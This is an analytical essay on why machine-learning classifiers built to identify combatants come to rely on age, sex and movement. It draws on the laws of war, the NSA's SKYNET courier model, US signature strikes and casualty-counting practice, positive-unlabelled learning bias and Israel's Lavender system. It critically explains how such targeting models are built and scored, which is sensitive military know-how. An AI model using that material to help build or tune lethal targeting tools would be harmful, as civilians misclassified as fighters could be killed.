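# Why classifiers trained to identify combatants come to rely on age, sex and movement

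## What a target classifier predicts and what it cannot observe

A target classifier is a computer model that takes data about a person and returns a score for how likely that person is to be a combatant. Such models appeal to armed forces mainly in wars against groups whose members wear no uniform and live among civilians. In these wars, analysts have phone records and video of far more people than they could study individually. The models use machine learning, which means they learn patterns from past cases and apply them to new people, rather than following rules written by an officer.

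A recurring worry is that these models rely on traits that have little to do with fighting, such as being a man of a certain age, travelling often, or using a phone in a particular way. None of these traits makes someone a lawful target, but they can still determine a person's score because no sensor records whether that person intends to attack, which is what a commander most wants to know. The model has to learn from substitutes for intent, and these can be poor indicators of it.

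### Who may be attacked

The laws of war separate combatants, whom the enemy may attack, from civilians, whom it may not. *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines combatants as the members of a warring party's armed forces, apart from medical personnel and chaplains. In a war between states, nearly everyone else is a civilian. The treaty also requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack, for example by wearing a uniform that shows their legal status at a distance. Where the nature of the fighting makes that impossible, they must at least carry their arms openly.

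Civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", a phrase that the treaties leave undefined. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published as its own, non-binding view, is the best-known attempt to define it. Under this guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets all three of its conditions. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among legally protected people and objects. It must cause that harm directly. It must also be designed to do so in support of one side and to the detriment of another. The loss of protection covers preparation for the act, the act itself, and travel to and from it, and then ends.

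Wars against armed groups are harder to fit into this scheme. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* notes that, strictly speaking, combatant status does not exist in them. Melzer fills the gap with the idea of a "continuous combat function". A person whose lasting role in the group is to carry out, prepare or command attacks counts as a member of its fighting force, and the enemy may attack him between operations too. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists stay civilians on this reading, and so do people who smuggle or repair weapons away from any specific operation. Melzer also rejects tests of membership based on abstract affiliation, family ties or other criteria prone to error. The boundary that a classifier is supposed to find is partly in dispute, because not every state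 accepts this account, which is the ICRC's. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts it with the approach in the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual.

A targeting officer has to decide whether a person is a combatant in a wide sense, meaning that the laws of war allow an attack on him because he either belongs to a fighting force or is directly participating in hostilities. If doubt remains after all feasible checks, Melzer's guidance requires the officer to presume that the person is protected. The standard is looser than in a criminal trial and depends on the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm that a mistake would do.

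The US Department of Defense did not adopt that presumption until July 2023. The earlier edition of its law of war manual, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, warned that fighters without uniforms might exploit a presumption of civilian status and that it could increase the danger to civilians. In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, announced that the manual now describes a legal duty to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective. The rule still depends on people to apply it, and Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that the department has since abolished several mechanisms meant to limit harm to civilians and replaced its most senior military lawyers. The encyclopedia article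 *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* counts 175 states that had ratified the protocol by June 2025, but the United States and Pakistan signed without ratifying and Israel never signed.

All of this assumes that someone can tell combatants from civilians, which is usually possible when fighting a regular army. The law professor Ashley Deeks observes in *Predicting Enemies* (2018) that it is much harder with groups such as al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. The US military struggles to establish people's affiliations and intentions, she notes, but must do so to comply with the law. Such groups seldom issue uniforms or identity cards. Some people join and leave repeatedly, some help under duress, and some farm by day and fight by night.

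### From intent to data

A target classifier uses sensor data to predict a recorded label. The label stands in for a person's legal status, which in turn stands in for the person's intent.

Intent is an unreliable guide to legal status. An army cook who has no wish to hurt anyone is a lawful target because he belongs to the armed forces. A villager who wants the foreign army to lose, and gives money to its enemies, is a civilian on Melzer's reading. A recruit whom an armed group has trained and equipped to fight can count as a member before he has fired a shot. Even a machine that could read minds would therefore need information about people's conduct and roles, because the legal tests depend on both.

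Status then has to become a label, the answer attached to a training example, such as "known militant". Because nobody can look up the true status of a member of a clandestine group, the label records what an analyst concluded on some date from the intelligence available then. The analyst may have been wrong, or the person may have since left the group. A civilian who joins one attack regains legal protection when he returns from it, but his database entry may stay for years.

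The label may also name something other than a legal category. The clearest public example is a set of June 2012 slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA), published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). The NSA's analysts wanted to find al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phones in Pakistan. They had seven known couriers as examples and assumed that phones drawn at random belonged to people who were not targets. "Courier" is an occupation, and whether a particular courier is directly participating in hostilities depends on what he carries, for whom, and how closely that is tied to an attack. Planners would have to determine this before a strike, but the slides include no step for doing so, perhaps because the aim was to gather intelligence. Deeks describes the NSA's algorithm as a way to find people who might have useful information.

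A model predicts the label from features, the individual items of data it receives. The NSA used 80 features for each phone, computed from network records. One was the number of different phone masts a handset had used, and the analysts found that couriers travelled more than typical Pakistani users. Such records show that someone moved or called, but not why. In Melzer's example, an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who uses a mobile phone to pass targeting information to an attacking air force would probably count as directly participating in hostilities. A man at the next table who phones his brother might leave much the same entry in the network's records. SIPRI's examples include prepaid phones, which are ordinary in some communities, and groups of armed men, who may be hunting or on their way to a festival.

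Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one that scored highest in the NSA's own results was probably Ahmed Zaidan's. The slide lists his number in a US terrorist database and his employer, the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Whatever the basis for the database entry, a reporter who covers militants has to travel, and the classifier's features could not distinguish his reasons for travelling from a courier's.

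A high score thus means only that a person's data resemble the data of people whom someone once labelled as combatants. Treating the score as evidence that the person is a fighter, let alone that he intends to attack, requires trusting every inference from the data to that conclusion.

### From data to a flag

Most classifiers of this kind are trained by supervised learning, which *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes as training on data that pair each input with the correct output, its label. The algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Developers test the model on examples held back from training, because a model that had only memorised its training data would score perfectly on that data.

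The NSA's analysts had only seven couriers to learn from, so they held out one at a time, trained on the other six and a random sample of 100,000 phones, and checked whether the model could find the courier they had held out. Their better model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree classifies a phone by applying a branching series of tests to its features. A simpler method, which measured how far each phone was from the couriers' average, did far worse.

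A model like this gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a person is flagged. Lowering it catches more fighters but also flags more civilians. The analysts wrote that their algorithms could find couriers with very few false alarms "if we're allowed to miss half of them". At that setting, the random forest wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. There were only seven couriers, so half is three or four people, which is very few to base an error rate on, and the 0.18% is correct only if the random phones really belonged to non-targets. The law does not supply a threshold either. Melzer's standard of doubt varies with the circumstances and does not translate into a fixed probability, so whoever sets the threshold has to judge how much doubt is tolerable.

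Three quantities describe what happens next. The false positive rate is the share of civilians whom the classifier wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of the whole population who are fighters. Precision is the share of flagged people who are in fact fighters, and it is the figure that matters most to anyone who acts on a flag. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of fighters whom the classifier detects and *f* the false positive rate, then

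precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose a region has a million adults, of whom 5,000 are fighters, a base rate of 0.5%. A classifier that detects 80% of fighters and has a false positive rate of 1% would flag 4,000 fighters and 9,950 of the 995,000 civilians. Its precision would be about 29%, meaning that roughly seven in ten flagged people are civilians. If 50,000 of the million adults were fighters, the same classifier's precision would be about 81%. A classifier with a low false positive rate can therefore still flag mostly civilians, and nobody can work out its precision without estimating the base rate, which is usually a guess in a war against a hidden group.

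Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that the NSA's false alarm rate of 0.18%, applied to all 55 million phones, would produce about 99,000 false alarms. The slides contain no sign that the agency flagged everyone above the score threshold for that rate. Its analysts looked at the highest scores. In a later version of the model, the top 500 included 21 phones that the agency had already selected for surveillance, which the analysts took as a sign that they were on the right track. This overlap shows agreement with the agency's earlier suspicions, but the model's precision cannot be determined from the slides because they do not establish who used the other 479 phones.

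### How age and sex reach the outcome

A trait can be an explicit input to the model. For example, a database may record each person's date of birth and sex, and the developers may include those fields as inputs.

Other features can also contain information about sex. If men in a region travel further than women, or own most of the phones, a model can use the information about sex in travel and phone data even without a column for sex. SIPRI warns that AI systems may find correlations their designers did not intend in proxies, the measurable traits used in place of ones that cannot be measured. The NSA's slides are about travel and phone behaviour and mention neither age nor sex. The public information is not enough to tell whether the 80 features encoded either one.

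People may also select by age and sex themselves after the model has finished. An officer who receives a list of flagged phones might approve only those that appear to belong to adult men. The list of people attacked would then depend on age and sex even if the model used neither. Such rules of thumb are older than the software. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) cites earlier research on the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets, an assumption closely tied to signature strikes, which are attacks on unidentified people whose behaviour matches a pattern linked to fighters.

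The right response depends on which of these is at work. Deleting the age field removes an explicit input, but travel data may still serve as a proxy for age. Even a thorough audit of the model will not uncover a rule that exists only in an officer's instructions.

### What outsiders can know

No outsider is known to have inspected the weights of an operational target classifier, the internal numbers that determine its scores. Deeks found little public information in 2018 about how far the US military already used algorithms in its operations, and secrecy still limits what anyone can claim. Leaked documents such as the NSA's give the closest view of how these classifiers work, because they include real features and error rates. But they are more than a decade old and present their findings as preliminary, and Popular Science cautioned that the agency might since have refined the method or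 abandoned it.

Officers who have worked with targeting systems can describe how they used a score and how long they spent checking it, but they are less able to say what produced it, because users see the output and perhaps a few inputs. Official statements are good evidence of the rules a military professes but weak evidence of what its software does. Legal and academic studies often reason from imagined cases. At a workshop in February 2025, SIPRI presented hypothetical systems to 15 experts. The example of a model mistaking armed hunters for fighters is an expert's view of what could go wrong, not a documented event.

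Civilian classifiers are the only ones researchers can inspect and test by changing an input and seeing how the score changes. These experiments can establish how learning algorithms behave under known conditions. Researchers have to infer that a military model behaves the same way, and that inference is only as strong as the similarity between the civilian and military labels and data.

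## How signature strikes made age, sex and behaviour count as evidence

American troops treated age, sex and movement as evidence of hostile intent decades before computers could score people on them. Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* reproduces a passage from the memoir of Colin Powell, later Secretary of State, that describes the practice in Vietnam. Soldiers called a military-age male a "MAM". When a helicopter pilot spotted a peasant he thought might be one, he would fire in front of him. If the man moved, as a frightened farmer could do as easily as a guerrilla, "his movement was judged evidence of hostile intent", and the pilot aimed the next burst at him.

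The label came back into use in the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. In Pakistan, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) conducted a drone campaign against people it could describe but whose names it did not know.

### Attacks without a name

Officials called an attack on a named person a "personality" strike. *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012), a New York Times article, describes how names got onto the list for Yemen and Somalia. Every week or so, more than 100 officials met by video to review suspects' biographies and challenge the evidence. One participant asked whether opening a gate for someone made a person a "facilitator". A name could take five or six sessions to approve, and it came off the list if the suspect no longer seemed an imminent threat. In a signature strike there is no biography to review, so the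 decision depends on how well the people on the screen fit a pattern.

Such strikes began in Pakistan's tribal areas in early 2008, under President George W. Bush. Operators had previously needed to confirm a suspected leader's identity. *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (Geographical Imaginations, 2012) quotes a New York Times report that the new rules let them attack a convoy that looked like one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if they judged the risk to civilians low. Bush loosened the standard again that summer. Zenko quotes an official from his administration who recalled, "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it."

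Barack Obama inherited signature strikes and at first disliked them. The CIA's deputy director told him that the agency could see many military-age males associated with terrorist activity but did not necessarily know who they were. Obama replied that this was not good enough, but he let the strikes in Pakistan continue. He refused to let commanders use them in Yemen, where his administration's first strike, in December 2009, had killed two neighbouring families as well as its target. By April 2012 al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch was seizing territory, and he allowed them there too. Officials called the Yemeni version "terrorist attack disruption strikes" and told Becker and Shane that its criteria were stricter because they required evidence of a threat to the United States.

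A strike on a named person could also depend on the sex of unnamed companions. In November 2002 the CIA killed Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner, in a car in Yemen, along with five other men. An analyst had recognised Harithi's voice on a satellite phone, but the agency did not know who all his companions were. The women in the group had left in a separate car. Zenko quotes an official as saying, "If the women hadn't gotten into another car, we wouldn't have fired." Zenko calls this the first signature strike, though it fits the definition poorly because the CIA had identified its target.

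Strikes on named targets could also hit the wrong person. In September 2010 American aircraft in Afghanistan attacked a convoy to kill a Taliban official. They killed Zabet Amanullah, an election agent, and nine other campaign workers. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network found that special forces had confused the two men after relying too heavily on phone tracking. "We were targeting the telephones," someone told her, according to Geographical Imaginations. The military continued to insist it had killed the right man.

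### The signatures

The US government has never published a list of its signatures. Outsiders rely on officials' remarks to journalists, many of them anonymous. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected examples from these remarks, including travelling in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, assembling a car bomb, and being in a large group of armed men.

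In *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013), the law professor Kevin Jon Heller identified 14 reported signatures and tested them against the laws of war. He concluded that some signature strikes plainly comply with those laws, while others either break them or need evidence that the United States is unlikely to have before an attack. The table gives his view of whether each signature, if true, is legally enough for a strike, and adds what the signature describes.

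| Reported signature | What it describes | Legally enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning attacks | Conduct | Yes |
| Transporting weapons | Conduct | Yes |
| Handling explosives | Conduct | Yes |
| Al-Qaeda compound | Place | Yes |
| Al-Qaeda training camp | Place | Yes |
| Operating a training camp | Conduct | Possibly |
| Training to join al-Qaeda | Conduct | Possibly |
| Facilitating terrorist activity | Conduct, loosely defined | Depends on the act |
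| Armed men travelling towards fighting | Conduct | Depends on their purpose |
| Rest area | Place | Depends on its use |
| Armed men in trucks in an al-Qaeda-controlled area | Conduct and place | No |
| "Suspicious" compound in an al-Qaeda-controlled area | Place | No |
| Consorting with known militants | Association | No |
| Military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity | Who the person is, and place | No |

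The last entry is the only one based on who a person is. Heller calls it a remnant of Vietnam. In a draft quoted in *Drones, My Lai, and Prosecuting the Powerful* (2012), he argues that nobody can infer membership of an armed group from a man's age and his presence in a place the CIA has chosen to attack. Consorting with militants is inadequate evidence for a similar reason. At most, it suggests that someone sympathises or collaborates with them, and neither makes him a lawful target.

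Descriptions of conduct are only slightly safer. Armed men in a truck may be a lawful target if they are on their way to carry out an attack but may not be if they are going home, and a camera shows the truck and the guns in both cases. "Facilitating" is even vaguer. Heller said in a lecture reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013) that it could lawfully cover guiding fighters or bringing them ammunition during combat, but not feeding them, lodging them or raising money.

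Even when a signature is legally sufficient for a strike, the people involved are not necessarily combatants. Weapons and a truck carrying them can themselves be military objectives. An attack on the truck may then be lawful even if the driver is a civilian, though the attacker would have to weigh the driver's death as collateral damage. Anyone who later recorded the driver as a militant because the strike was lawful would be confusing the truck's status with the driver's.

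Heller also asks whether the evidence shows that people were doing what the signature describes. Some State Department officials thought the CIA was too easily satisfied. Becker and Shane reported their joke that the agency would take "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a terrorist training camp. Sceptics noted that men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be bomb-makers or farmers. Officials who defended the strikes told reporters that the strikes were based on days of drone surveillance and other sources. Heller answered in the lecture that confirming membership takes intercepted communications and human informants, which are likely to be scarcest in the remote areas where the most contested strikes took place.

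Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, described the bluntest reported signature on the list. According to ProPublica, he said in November 2012 that "the definition is a male between the ages of 20 and 40". AOAV's *‘Military Age Males’ in US Drone Strikes* also quotes him as saying that one man's combatant might be another's "chump who went to a meeting". Munter had seen the programme up close, but he had also complained about it to colleagues, and his remark reads more like a critic's summary than a quotation from a rule.

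### Counting the dead

In May 2012 Becker and Shane reported that Obama had embraced a disputed method of counting civilian casualties. Citing several unnamed administration officials, they wrote that the method "in effect" treated every man of fighting age who died in a strike zone as a combatant, unless specific intelligence cleared him after his death. As "in effect" indicates, they were describing what the method amounted to, not quoting a written instruction.

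Counterterrorism officials defended the method as simple logic, saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or found with a senior al-Qaeda figure, were "probably up to no good". Others in the government complained about it to the White House. One called it "guilt by association" and said of the CIA, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are." Three former senior intelligence officials did not believe the administration's claim that strikes in Pakistan under Obama had killed fewer than ten civilians.

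The report described a rule for counting deaths, which determines how a death is recorded. A targeting rule determines whom the military may attack. An armed force could forbid its crews to attack a man for being 30 and male, yet still record an unidentified 30-year-old man as an enemy if he died beside the intended target. Some later accounts treat the two rules as one. AOAV, for example, presents the newspaper's sentence as the test of who is a legitimate target.

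Obama had told the CIA that he wanted to decide personally on any strike where it lacked "near certainty" that no civilians would die. If dead men count as combatants by default, the agency will appear to meet this standard more often than it does, and future planners will see little reason for caution. Becker and Shane similarly wrote that the counting method "did little to box him in".

At first, the government declined to comment on the record for ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths*. But an anonymous official said the report was "not wrong" that the government assumed all fighting-age males in a house were involved if it knew people there were building bombs or plotting an attack.

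In May 2013, the White House formally denied that it deemed all military-age males near a target to be combatants. The denial, in a footnote to its *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force*, said that such males may be non-combatants. Outside "areas of active hostilities", the document required near certainty that the terrorist target was present and that no non-combatants would be hurt. It did not clearly end attacks on unidentified people. The fuller text, which the government released in 2016, allowed strikes on an identified high-value terrorist "or other lawful terrorist target", as Utah Public Radio (2016) reported. The rules also did not apply along Pakistan's border with Afghanistan, where most CIA drone strikes had taken place.

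That exemption emerged when Charlie Savage of The New York Times questioned Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, at a conference in 2016. *Brian Egan's ASIL speech and questions about rules for drone strikes* (Savage, 2016) also includes their exchange about the dead, in which Savage asked how the government would record a military-age male who died near a target if it knew nothing else about him. Egan answered that nobody counted as a combatant "solely by virtue of his being a military-age male", before or after a strike, and that officials looked at a variety of factors. He did not name the factors or say how officials would classify someone if they had no other information. If being near the target was a sufficient additional factor, his denial and the 2012 report could both be true.

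Leaked slides on Operation Haymaker, a military campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan in 2012 and 2013, suggest a similar default. As Savage describes them, 56 strikes killed 35 intended targets and 219 other people, and the military recorded all 219 as enemies killed in action, listing none as civilian or unknown. Analysts are very unlikely to have established that every one of the 219 was a fighter, though all of them could have been. Former Air Force personnel said in a brief cited in *Ahmed Salem Bin Ali Jaber v. United States*, a 2017 appeals court opinion about a strike in Yemen, that the dead "were often classified as 'enemy kills'" when nobody knew who they were. Haymaker was a military operation, however, and the 2012 report was mainly about the CIA, so neither the slides nor the brief proves that the two organisations shared a rule.

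### A category nobody defined

In *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*, the political scientist Sarah Shoker (2018) argues that the label "military-age male" marked boys and men for different treatment but did not mean "combatant". The Bush administration had used it extensively in counterinsurgency, before it appeared in the casualty counts. Counterinsurgency aims to win over the population as well as defeat the insurgents, so it requires a great deal of information about who lives where and knows whom. In Shoker's account, soldiers used the label as a code for where to look. American policy marked women and some children for protection, while it treated men and older boys as a risk to monitor and contain.

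Treating age and sex as evidence had consequences other than air strikes for many people. Zenko notes that in unsecured parts of Afghanistan, soldiers could require any male aged 15 to 70 to have a biometric scan, which records physical features such as fingerprints. Shoker connects the same reasoning to the detention of boys under 18 at Guantanamo Bay and in other US military prisons, where, she writes, some were tortured. At the same time, the United States was condemning the Taliban and al-Qaeda for recruiting children.

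Zenko found no definition of "military-age male" in military doctrine, and the ages vary with the source. The scans started at 15, Shoker puts the threshold at 16, and Munter's version ran from 20 to 40. People watching from a distance can only estimate age. In 2010 a drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for three hours. According to Geographical Imaginations, the crew took the vehicles for a convoy, cylindrical objects for rifles, adolescents for "military-aged males", and prayer for a sign of the Taliban. Helicopters then attacked and killed at least 23 people, all of them civilians according to this account. Calling the adolescents men made the crew's other guesses seem more plausible, and believing there were rifles made it easier to see the adolescents as men.

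Shoker argues more broadly that assumptions about gender shaped how American institutions distinguished fighters from civilians, and the Uruzgan case fits that claim well. It is harder to say how much weight age and sex carried in an ordinary strike decision, because crews saw them together with vehicles, weapons and places, and the government has not released the records needed to separate their effects.

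### How many strikes, and how many civilians

Heller and others say that the vast majority of American drone strikes were signature strikes, but the evidence is indirect. Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) cites a Reuters report that only 8% of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were top-tier targets or mid-to-high-level organisers, whose names the CIA might have known. But this figure counts deaths rather than strikes, and a single strike on a named leader can also kill several unknown guards. The article also cites a US official who said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes had, a comparison that leaves out everyone killed who was not wanted. Signature strikes were probably the majority in Pakistan, but no published figure gives their share.

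The total number of strikes is clearer. According to Shoker, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, counted 57 under Bush and 563 under Obama. The US government acknowledged between 64 and 116 civilian deaths outside areas of active hostilities from 2009 to 2015. The Bureau estimated between 380 and 801.

Shoker attributes much of this gap to whether boys and men count as civilians, and points out that the two sides' minimum totals for everyone killed were close: 2,436 for the government and 2,753 for the Bureau. But the totals differ by 317 people and the minimum civilian counts by 316, so the numbers would fit just as well if the Bureau had found some 300 civilian deaths that the government missed altogether. The Bureau's definition could also have raised its civilian count, because it classed people who did not wield arms as civilians, which could include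 unarmed members of a fighting force whom the laws of war allow an enemy to attack. The counting rule may well explain part of the gap, but we cannot tell how much from the totals.

Data on the sex of the dead need similar care. AOAV reports that men made up 99.6% of the people killed by drones in Pakistan whose sex was known, based on the Bureau's list of names. That percentage leaves out children. The list has 607 men, 3 women and 101 children, so men were about 85% of the people it classifies. The share of men would also be high if the strikes had hit only fighters, since most fighters were men. To show that crews relied on sex, researchers would need data on the men and women the crews watched but did not attack.

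Surveillance can miss people altogether. In January 2015 a strike killed the al-Qaeda leader Ahmad al Farouq and two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. According to *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?*, the government was not certain whom it was targeting. A pattern of behaviour around a building could suggest that militants were inside without revealing that they held hostages.

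### Unidentified people on boats

*Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones* (2023) described signature strikes on unknown individuals as something the United States had once done. Two years later, American forces were again killing people without always knowing who they were. On 2 September 2025 they killed 11 people when they destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that President Donald Trump said was carrying drugs for a Venezuelan gang. Dozens of similar strikes followed in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, continuing into 2026. After a closed briefing in October 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, told reporters that Pentagon officials had said they did not need to identify the individuals on a boat before attacking it. This is an opponent's account of a secret meeting, and officials may have known more in some cases. NBC News reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, who oversaw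 the first attack, told lawmakers that all 11 of the dead had been on a list of people the military could target.

Where the crew was unidentified, the case for attacking rested on the boat's suspected cargo and its supposed link to a gang. Many of the signatures used in Pakistan were also based on objects or associations. Whether smuggling drugs can make anyone a lawful military target is disputed.

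### What a learning system could inherit

A model trained after such a campaign could inherit its categories. Soldiers used "military-age male" without an exact age range, but if a database has a field for it, someone has to decide whether it starts at 15, 16 or 20, and the software will then apply that choice to everyone.

A classifier could also inherit features from signature strikes. Visits to a compound, travel in a convoy, movement towards a border and contact with a known militant are all easy to turn into numbers, but the purpose of the visit or journey is not. Analysts in Afghanistan had already turned "consorting with known militants" into a number without machine learning. The journalist Gareth Porter, quoted by Geographical Imaginations, described a method that counted calls and visits to people already on the military's target list. Someone with several such links was likely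 to be added to the list, whether he was a fellow fighter or a relative, because the method did not distinguish between kinds of relationship.

In a strike database, a dead man recorded as an enemy killed in action looks like a confirmed combatant, and a developer could use his record as a training example. No public document shows that the United States trained a target classifier on its strike records, and the NSA's courier model used seven known couriers instead. Shoker warns that automating target selection may reproduce human bias, but her evidence comes from the people and institutions that ran the strikes, not from a trained model.

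## How training labels teach a model whom the military suspected

An army that wants to train a target classifier starts with a list of people it believes to be fighters. The names may come from interrogations, captured documents, informers or the records of earlier strikes. The list omits every fighter the army has failed to notice, and the army seldom has a matching list of confirmed civilians. The developers therefore have some positive examples and a very large population whose status is uncertain.

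Training on such data is called positive-unlabelled learning. It works well if the known cases are a fair sample of all cases. Otherwise, the model learns a mixture of who fights and whom the army tends to notice, and no one can separate the two using the data alone.

### Learning from an incomplete list

The standard argument for the method comes from *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008). Elkan and Noto used a database of several thousand proteins that help send signals across cell membranes. Nobody keeps a database of proteins that don't do this. They wrote that a biologist asked for counterexamples could only answer "all other proteins", but some of those proteins belong in the database, and their purpose was to find them.

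Their reasoning carries over directly to fighters. Let *x* stand for a person's features. If the list contains no civilians, a person is on it only if he is a fighter and the army has noticed him, so

P(labelled | *x*) = *e*(*x*) · P(fighter | *x*).

Here *e*(*x*) is the chance that a fighter with traits *x* is already on the list. Bekker and Davis (2018) call it the propensity score in their survey of the field, *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*. An ordinary learning algorithm that treats listed people as positives and everyone else as negatives will estimate the left-hand side of the equation, but the army wants the last term on the right.

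Elkan and Noto showed when this mismatch is harmless. If the army has found the same share of every type of fighter, *e*(*x*) is a constant, *c*, and P(fighter | *x*) equals P(labelled | *x*) divided by *c*. Dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so an army that only wanted to rank people could use the raw scores. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative cases, they labelled only a fifth of the positives. They estimated *c* at 0.193 from 20 labelled examples, when the true value was 0.2, and the resulting classifier closely matched one trained on all the labels.

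They called their condition "selected completely at random", and later researchers doubt that it often holds. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, write that most data of this kind suffer from selection bias, for example because the labelled cases were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, say that the condition is seldom met in practice. Their examples include blocklists of malicious internet activity, which tend to contain types that are already widely known. Bekker and Davis point out that whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on her social position and how bad her symptoms are. A model trained on diagnoses will therefore partly predict who goes to the doctor.

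*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that doctors test healthy people as well as ill ones but may store only the positive results. An army that investigated people and kept no record of those it cleared would similarly lose its only confirmed examples of civilians, which would be the most useful evidence for training.

### How a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 40 to 1

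Suppose a region has 100,000 men and 100,000 women, and that 4% of the men and 1% of the women take part in fighting. The army has spent years looking for men, so half of the male fighters are on its list but only one in twenty of the female fighters.

| | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take part in fighting | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 to 1 |
| Take part and are on the list | 2,000 | 50 | 40 to 1 |
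| True chance of being a fighter | 4% | 1% | 4 to 1 |
| Chance of being on the list, which the model learns | 2% | 0.05% | 40 to 1 |

Women are a fifth of the fighters but only about 2% of the list. Elkan and Noto's correction does not fix this, because it assumes that the army is equally likely to list any fighter. The list contains 41% of all fighters, so the correction divides the scores for men and women by 0.41. This gives 4.9% for men, which is a little too high, and 0.12% for women, which is about an eighth of the true rate. Because both scores are divided by the same number, the ratio between them stays at 40 to 1.

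The distortion can also put individuals in the wrong order. Suppose a woman's other features give her a 50% chance of being a fighter, and a man's give him a 10% chance. If a fighter's chance of being on the list depends only on sex, and is 5% for women and 50% for men, her score will be 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025, and his will be 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. The model ranks the man higher even though he is probably a civilian.

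Bekker and Davis describe a milder bias, in which the people most likely to be fighters are also the most likely to be listed, and nothing else affects who gets listed. The model's scores are then wrong, but they still rank people correctly by how likely they are to be fighters. A list of the most blatant cases might come close to this. The ranking can be wrong when two people who are equally likely to be fighters have different chances of being noticed, as the man and the woman do here.

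Nobody could tell from the list alone whether the model in the example is wrong. Suppose instead that only 0.1% of the women took part in fighting and that the army had found half of them. The list would again contain 2,000 men and 50 women, but the true ratio would now be 40 to 1, and the model would be right. More data from the same list would not help analysts tell the two cases apart. They would need to know how many female fighters the army had missed, which they might estimate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of women.

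If the analysts knew *e*(*x*), they could divide each group's score by its own value and recover the true 4% and 1%. But this correction is fragile for groups in which the army has found few of the fighters, and those groups need it most. *PUe* (2026), a paper on such a method, warns that mistakes in the estimated propensity can cause large errors when the estimate is close to zero. In the example, if the army had found one in twenty female fighters but the analysts thought it had found one in a hundred, they would calculate that 5% of women were fighters, and women would look more dangerous than men.

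Kumagai and colleagues propose a way round this. In their method, each labelled example comes with a measure of confidence that it is positive, and only the order of these measures has to be right. For a target list, they might come from analysts' grades of how sure they were, but those grades would have to be free of the habits of suspicion that shaped the list. The method also requires every type of fighter to have some chance of being listed, because reweighting the examples cannot make up for the absence of female fighters if the army has never listed a woman.

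### What is known about Lavender

The best-documented case of a military scoring people this way is Israeli. In February 2023 an officer introduced as Colonel Yoav, who led the artificial intelligence centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, spoke at a conference at Tel Aviv University. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he described a system that finds dangerous people from "a list of previously incriminated people" in seconds, a task that had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks. He said the unit's AI tools helped produce 200 new targets during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, and that the unit updated the system about 150 times during that operation.

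The Jerusalem Post quoted him as saying that the unit took an original subgroup, worked out its close circle of personal connections, calculated relevant features and ranked people. The unit then chose a threshold. In a September 2024 question-and-answer document, Human Rights Watch identified the method in the presentation as positive-unlabelled learning.

The name Lavender became public in April 2024 through *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) for +972 Magazine and Local Call. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said that Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. It had learned from data on known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the two main armed groups in Gaza. At its peak it marked some 37,000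 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

Human Rights Watch believes that the tool described in the colonel's talk was either Lavender or another that used the same underlying technology. The talk is good evidence that Unit 8200 had trained a model on a list of suspects, but it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that this model was Lavender.

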